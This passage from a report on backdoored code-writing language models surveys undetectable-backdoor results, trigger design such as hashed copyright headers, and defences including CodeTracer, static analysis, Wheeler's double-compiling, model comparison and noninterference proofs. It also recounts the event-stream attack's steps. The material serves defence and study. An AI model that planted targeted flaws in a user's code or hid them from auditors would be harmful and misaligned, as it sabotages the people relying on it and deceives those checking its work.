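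Someone with the weights might notice the checking procedure. The stronger result covers this case, but only for particular kinds of model. The main example is a model that uses random Fourier features, a method in which the developer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the weights that combine its outputs. The attacker instead draws those numbers from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret direction. Moving an input along that direction changes the answer. Even with all the weights and the training data, an auditor can't efficiently tell this model from an honestly trained one, assuming that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers have good reason to believe it is, because solving it would also solve well-studied lattice problems.

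Language models don't have this simple structure, so the stronger theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits into transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so that a defender who has the weights can't feasibly trigger the backdoor. But the defender may still notice the unusual circuit. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended full undetectability to language models under stronger assumptions, including that the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it.

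These results show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't show that ordinary poisoning produces them. Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-response backdoors that researchers had planted with ordinary fine-tuning. A signature is an awkward trigger for targeted code because Alice's files don't normally contain one. The attacker would have to get it into the model's context when she uses it, perhaps through an issue report. The attacker could instead use her copyright header as the trigger and store only its hash in the model. An outsider couldn't recover the header from the hash, but Alice could set off the backdoor by testing the model on her own files.

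### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor in order to stop it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan made this argument in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), partly in reply to the earlier theorem. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function f of the input. To learn f(x), the user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

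f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The correct answer for an input x can sometimes be computed by combining a model's answers to several questions, each of which looks random on its own. A trigger in x then never reaches the model intact, and if the model is right about nearly all random inputs, the result is very likely correct. This has been proven for linear functions, polynomials and some others, but the proofs depend on the mathematical structure of those functions. Nobody knows how to get a bug fix by combining a model's answers to random requests.

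A simpler version of the idea may still help with code. Changing one character normally makes a digital signature invalid, so a tool that strips comments, renames variables and rephrases the request should disrupt a signature or any other exact trigger. It would do less against a model that recognises a project from many clues. Exact triggers are the hardest to find but the easiest to disrupt. A concept trigger may survive rewriting, but an auditor has more chances to find it because similar prompts also activate it.

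Changing the weights is less predictable. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of these had no control over the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed it. The researchers knew the trigger, which a defender usually would not. Retraining can also make a backdoor harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this happened in *Sleeper Agents* after training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour.

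### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If testing misses a backdoor and somebody later finds the harmful code, investigators can try to identify the fine-tuning examples that taught the model to write it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer for this purpose. A user reports the request and the model's answer, and the company that fine-tuned the model then runs CodeTracer's three stages.

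1. **Fingerprint.** A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, describes what makes the code unsafe, leaving out details such as variable names. It also extracts the harmful snippet.
2. **Narrowing.** A second model converts the snippet and every function in the fine-tuning data into lists of numbers that represent what the code does. CodeTracer keeps the 500 training files with the closest match.
3. **Attribution.** GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

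In most tests, the fine-tuning data contained 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones. The researchers tried eight published attacks with three kinds of flaw, including the disabled certificate check described at the start of this report. CodeTracer missed between 0 and 3 per cent of the poisoned files, while most of the rival methods missed more than half. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

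In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean files, a false-positive rate that rounds to zero partly because there were so many of them. Only 20 files were poisoned, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. A company can delete 40 harmless files without much loss, but it shouldn't accuse their authors without checking. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that the three flaws often appear in ordinary code, so the false-positive rate means little unless the clean files included similar examples. An attacker could also submit a fake report to get somebody else's code blamed, and Gao and colleagues suggest having a person review reports first.

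CodeTracer is hard to use on targeted code mainly because it starts with a known bad answer. The victim may be the only person who receives one, and has to notice it. The investigator then needs the fine-tuning data, which somebody who downloads an open model rarely has, and the method assumes that the model was clean before fine-tuning. It might also fail against the attack by Rubel and colleagues, in which the model learns a flaw from poisoned files that never contain it, because CodeTracer's last stage looks for files with the same unsafe behaviour as the bad answer. Gao and colleagues did not test CodeTracer against that attack.

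## What checking the code can show

A model that only writes code can harm Alice only through the code she runs, even though its weights may contain a behaviour that no test has activated. That code is finite and readable, and the rules of the programming language determine what each line does. If the program contains no harmful lines, Alice doesn't need to know what would have triggered the model to write them.

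Anyone checking the code has to check everything that will run. A program may download libraries during the build or fetch more instructions while it runs, and a coding agent may have changed other files.

### Reading the code

A human reviewer can question anything in the code, including whether a line has any reason to be there. But people often overlook flaws they aren't looking for. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional developers do security-related tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None mentioned security in their first prompt, though some had just described the relevant danger in an interview. Only two caught security flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 43 per cent. The developers were also trying to finish a task rather than audit somebody else's work.

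*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a larger study of how well developers judge their own results. In it, 44 professional developers worked with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would assess security. None produced a fully secure program either way, and many didn't realise theirs was insecure.

*SeRe* (2026) summarizes older research in which reviewers often flagged bugs that depend on the timing of events but often missed SQL injection. A study of 3,126 open-source projects found fewer vulnerabilities where reviews were thorough, while the number of reviewers made little difference. Alice would therefore probably gain more from one careful reader than from several hurried ones. Even a careful reader may miss a security check that the model left out.

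### Tests, and how often working code is insecure

Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Most check that the intended features work, and few check for behavior the program shouldn't have. The patches that agents wrote from malicious issue reports could therefore pass every test and still contain a vulnerability.

Working code is often insecure by accident. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured this with SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 tasks from 108 open-source projects. For each task, they found a feature whose vulnerability the project had later fixed, removed the feature, and asked an agent to write it again. They then ran two sets of tests written by the project's developers, one to check whether the feature worked and one to check for the known vulnerability. The table gives some of their results.

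| Agent framework and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 61.0% | 10.5% | 83% |
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5% | 8.5% | 60% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3 Pro | 53.5% | 9.0% | 83% |

These rates overstate the danger of ordinary requests, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had already got wrong and kept only tasks in which the vulnerable version passed the ordinary tests. The models also date from 2025. But Gemini 3 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor with almost no gain in secure solutions, so a model that programs better does not necessarily write safer code.

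Warnings didn't help much. Every prompt already included a general reminder about security. When the researchers also told Claude 4 Sonnet which kind of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that worked fell to 56 per cent, and the share that both worked and were secure stayed at 10.5 per cent.

Such a flaw can look harmless. In one case, Claude was asked to write the password check for Django, a framework for building websites, and its version returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The faster reply lets an outsider work out which usernames exist, even though returning early seems efficient.

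If accidental flaws are this common, finding a flaw gives Alice very little evidence that someone planted it. Suppose that one program in 1,000 contains a planted flaw, and that 83 per cent of the others contain an accidental one. Only about one in 830 flawed programs would then contain a planted flaw. If accidental flaws affected just 1 per cent of the others, it would be about one in 11. An attacker can therefore choose a mistake that models often make, and the victim will probably fix it without asking why it was there.

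### Static analysis

Static analysers search code for dangerous patterns without running it. They can examine parts of a program that the tests never reach, including a branch that runs only on Alice's computer. They need so little computing power that developers can run them on every change, but in recent studies they missed many flaws and raised many false alarms.

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, tested versions of three analysers, CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep, on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired pieces of C and C++ code. They counted the warnings in the files that each repair had changed. For every version, treating more warnings as a sign of vulnerability distinguished the two groups about as well as a coin toss, with an AUROC between 0.495 and 0.526.

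*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports better results on code written by language models, 39 per cent of which was vulnerable. The table compares the two studies, with the share of warnings that were wrong calculated from their published figures.

| Analyser and code | Vulnerable samples flagged | Flagged samples that were not vulnerable |
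|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, open-source C and C++ | 46.5% | 51% |
| Semgrep, model-written code | 54% | 48% |
| CodeQL, model-written code | 34% | 33% |

Some of the warnings counted as wrong may be correct, because repaired code can still contain another vulnerability, and the study of model-written code checked each sample for only one kind. The first row may also overstate the analyser's accuracy, because a warning anywhere in the right file counted as a detection. When Tang and colleagues examined the cases where CodeQL's score had dropped most, only 6 of 39 warnings included a line that the repair had changed.

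An analyser can also report success when part of its analysis has failed. In the C and C++ study, every Semgrep run reported success, but 79 per cent contained a message about code Semgrep couldn't read or a rule that ran out of time. An empty list of warnings may just mean that the tool skipped the file.

False alarms are the easier problem to reduce. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes changes to CodeQL's rules that removed 81.8 per cent of the false alarms the researchers had reviewed in Java code. The researchers designed the changes around those same alarms, so the changes could remove a smaller share of false alarms in new code.

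Analysers look for known patterns, and an attacker can test code against the same tools in advance. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a poisoned model could suggest vulnerable code that both static analysers and other language models failed to flag.

### Wheeler's second compiler

Another way to check a program is to compare it with one from a different source. The best-known defence against Thompson's compiler attack is based on this idea, and *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains and defends it. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, and Alice has its source code. She proceeds as follows.

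1. She compiles the source with the suspect compiler and confirms that the result matches the suspect binary. Thompson's compiler would pass this step, but a mismatch would show that she hasn't reproduced the original conditions.
2. She compiles the same source with a second compiler that she trusts. The new binary won't match the suspect one, since different compilers normally produce different machine code.
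3. She uses this new binary to compile the source once more.
4. She compares the result of step 3 with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

The two should match because, if the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it and the binary from step 2 are translations of the same source. They contain different instructions but do the same job, so they should produce the same output from the same input. If the suspect compiler contained Thompson's hidden rules, its binary would include them and the binary from step 3 would not.

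Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as it does not interfere with this particular job. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to escape detection, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack.

A match proves only that the binary corresponds to its source, and somebody still has to read that source. Wheeler gives the example of an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 that made it quietly add usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. His method wouldn't typically detect that.

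### Comparing the work of several models

Alice can't compare two language models in the same way, because a request in English doesn't determine the program. If she asks two models to add up a list of prices, she may get either of these:

```
total = sum(prices)
```

```
total = 0
for p in prices:
    total = total + p
```

Both programs are correct, but a bit-by-bit comparison would report a difference. With longer programs, it would do so almost every time. She could instead run both and compare their results, but if one misbehaves only under a rare condition, she would catch it only if her test inputs included that condition.

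McDanel proposes replacing the exact match with a measure of how natural each program looks to other models. Several models answer the same request. Each model then reads the others' programs and calculates how probable it finds every token, given the tokens before it. For program cᵢ, which has |cᵢ| tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, model Mⱼ's average is

L(cᵢ, Mⱼ) = (1/|cᵢ|) Σ log P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, Mⱼ)

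Each program's score is minus the average of L over the models that didn't write it, and the user picks the program with the lowest score. If one model has a backdoor, the others should assign low probability to its malicious code, which would raise that program's score.

McDanel does not report an experiment, and he acknowledges that the malicious part must be fairly large compared with the whole program for the method to detect it. If a program has 400 tokens with an average surprise of 0.30, and an attacker changes four of them so that each has a surprise of 5, the score rises only to about 0.35. Unusual variable names could easily raise it as much. Looking only at the few most surprising tokens would avoid this dilution but would also flag many harmless oddities. Some attacks wouldn't look surprising at all, because the method favours typical code, which may be insecure. For example,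 plenty of public code switches off certificate checks, so other models may assign it low surprise.

The models must also have different origins. Engineers have long tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote, which works best if the teams' mistakes are independent. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of the same T tests, independence predicts about

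F₁F₂ / T

shared failures. Two programs that each fail 10 tests out of 100 should have about one failure in common. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that programs by different people shared far more failures than this.

Programs written by models also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents and a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failed cases from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the possible groups of three had no failures.

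In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit with twelve models and 224 contest problems. Groups of five raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Groups drawn from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent.

These experiments counted accidental mistakes, so they don't directly measure protection against sabotage. Two models may misread the same ambiguous sentence, but they are very unlikely to insert the same deliberate flaw by chance. They could still share one if both learned it from the same poisoned web pages, if one is a modified copy of the other, or if one was trained on the other's answers.

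Users can't always tell which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the benchmark questions that both got wrong, although no public statement connects the two. It also reports that more accurate models tended to share more errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, and the paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. None of these results concerns code, but developers of coding models use much of the same public material.

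The models do have some different strengths. Zhao and colleagues listed the kinds of weakness that each of their three models avoided more than a quarter of the time, and 58 per cent of these did not overlap. Alice can use this by comparing the programs' security decisions instead of their text. If two of the programs check the server's certificate and the third doesn't, she knows to question that part of the third program.

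### Asking again without the name

Alice can also compare a model with itself, so she doesn't need a second model with a different history. She removes names, paths and licence headers from the context, asks for the same code again, and looks for security flaws that appear in only one version.

She needs several answers with her company's name and several without it, but a few of each are enough if the backdoor is reliable. Suppose the same flaw appears in all five answers with the name and in none of the five without it. If the name made no difference, the chance of all five flaws falling in the answers with the name would be only 1 in 252. If the model sabotaged one answer in 50, she would usually see no sabotage in so few attempts.

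A real difference would show that the code depends on something she removed. That might not be her identity, because a file path or a comment can also reveal which libraries the project uses. She can narrow it down by replacing her company's name with that of a similar company and changing nothing else. If the flaw then disappears, the model is responding to the name, though not necessarily because anyone planted a backdoor.

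If she finds no difference, the model may still have recognised her project from the task or the style of the code. Whatever the comparison shows, she can use the code written without her name, which no trigger that depends on her name can have affected.

### Code that waits for its victim

With run-time targeting, everyone receives the same program, so comparing Alice's copy with Bob's doesn't reveal the targeting. But the program must detect where it is running, and a checker can look for the lines that do this.

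The malicious component in event-stream, for example, used the importing project's description as its decryption key, so its payload worked only for the Copay wallet. npm set out the steps after the attack:

1. The component read encrypted data from a file disguised as test material.
2. It decrypted and ran part of that data, which then decrypted a second piece.
3. When a developer at Copay ran a release script, the code wrote that second piece into another library that would become part of the finished wallet.
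4. On the customer's device, the new code sent the private keys of rich accounts to the attacker's server.

The encryption hid the payload and the target's name, so a reviewer could not have identified the victim from the code alone. But anyone who unscrambled the text could see that the component used a project's description to decrypt a file. Event-stream helps programs process streams of data, which doesn't require decrypting files this way.

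Running the component in an ordinary test environment would probably have revealed less. Copay first said no affected version had reached the public, then confirmed that the malicious code was in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0.

Some programs identify their target by username, network-adapter address, time zone or location on disk. A checker can list every place where a program reads such information and ask whether the program needs it. This is easy for a function that sorts a list and much harder for a large application, which may have good reasons to read all of it.

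A program can also identify its target from the data it is meant to process. Payroll software, for example, has to read the employer's registration number, so a reviewer wouldn't find that suspicious. Or a program can get its instructions from a remote server, which can send different ones to one customer. The condition that selects the target is then on the server, and a reviewer of the program can find only the connection and the code that carries out the instructions.

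### Proving that identity has no effect

Suppose Alice wants assurance that a program never treats her differently, however cleverly somebody has hidden the condition. The property she needs is noninterference. Let u be the user's identity and x everything else the program receives. A program P has this property if

P(u, x) = P(u′, x) for every x and every pair u, u′

This ten-line Python program violates it:

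```
import getpass

def shipping_cost(weight_kg):
    name = getpass.getuser()
    rate = 4
    if name == "alice":
        rate = 5
    cost = rate * weight_kg
    cost = round(cost, 2)
    return cost
```

For a 10-kilogram parcel, Bob pays 40 and Alice pays 50. Neither run looks wrong on its own, because a rate of 5 could be proper. Detecting the violation requires comparing two runs that differ only in the name. The name affects the price only by deciding whether one line runs, so a tool that followed only copied data would miss the connection.

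Testing would reveal the problem only if the tester tried the name "alice". Formal verification covers every name at once by proving a mathematical statement about the program. One method is to compare two copies of the program, given the same weight but possibly different names, and try to prove that their results are equal. The proof fails for the program above because the names "alice" and "bob" can give different results. Deleting the line that reads the name and the two lines that test it makes both copies calculate four times the weight, so the proof succeeds for all names and weights.

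In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. Alice doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if it was a model she suspects, because a false proof should fail the check. She does have to trust the checker, the compiler that later translates the program, and the computer that runs it. A compiler like Thompson's could put a condition back into the program after the proof was complete.

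No tool can decide noninterference correctly for every program. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. A direct proof starts with any program Q and builds a new one that runs Q, discards its output and then prints the user's name. The new program violates noninterference exactly when Q finishes. A perfect tool could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

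The theorem is a limited obstacle because Alice doesn't need an answer for every program. She can refuse code that comes without a proof and ask the model to write something simpler. She would reject some harmless programs this way, but she wouldn't accept a harmful one just because the check was inconclusive.

A greater difficulty is stating exactly what to prove. Many programs have to treat people differently, for example by opening only their own files. The specification has to allow these differences and forbid the rest, but an attack can use the differences it allows. The specification must also count everything that matters as input or output. Claude's flawed password check revealed which usernames existed through the time it took to reply. A proof about returned values alone would not cover this leak. If the proof treats a remote server's replies as part of x, it assumes that everyone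 gets the same reply, and the server can still single Alice out.

Wheeler has a formal proof for his own method, and he similarly points out that an attacker can defeat it only by making one of the proof's assumptions false. The proof is still useful because it gives the defender a definite list of assumptions to protect.

Noninterference also permits any harm that doesn't depend on who runs the program. A model could recognise Alice's company and give it a payment program that never checks certificates. The program would satisfy noninterference because it is equally unsafe for everybody who runs it, even though the model wrote it to harm one customer. To exclude such flaws, someone would have to think of each further property the program should have, such as never sending data to a server whose certificate it hasn't checked, and Alice would need a proof that the program has it.

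### Limiting what the code can do

When Alice can't prove enough about a program, she can restrict it. The operating system or a sandbox can deny it access to the network, most files or other programs, whatever its code contains.

The restrictions have to fit the individual parts of a program. A Bitcoin wallet needs both the private keys and a network connection, so limits on the wallet as a whole might not have stopped event-stream's payload from stealing the keys. But the component that processed streams didn't need to write files. If Copay's build system had denied it that permission, it couldn't have altered the other library. A list of approved servers could also have stopped the finished wallet from sending keys to the attacker.

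Restrictions can't prevent harm that a program can do while performing its intended task. A shipping calculator with no access to files or the network can still overcharge, and a database program needs access to the same records that a flawed query would expose. Blocking an action also doesn't show why the program attempted it. If the shipping calculator tries to contact an unknown server, it may be trying to steal data, or it may contain a clumsy update check that the model copied from elsewhere.
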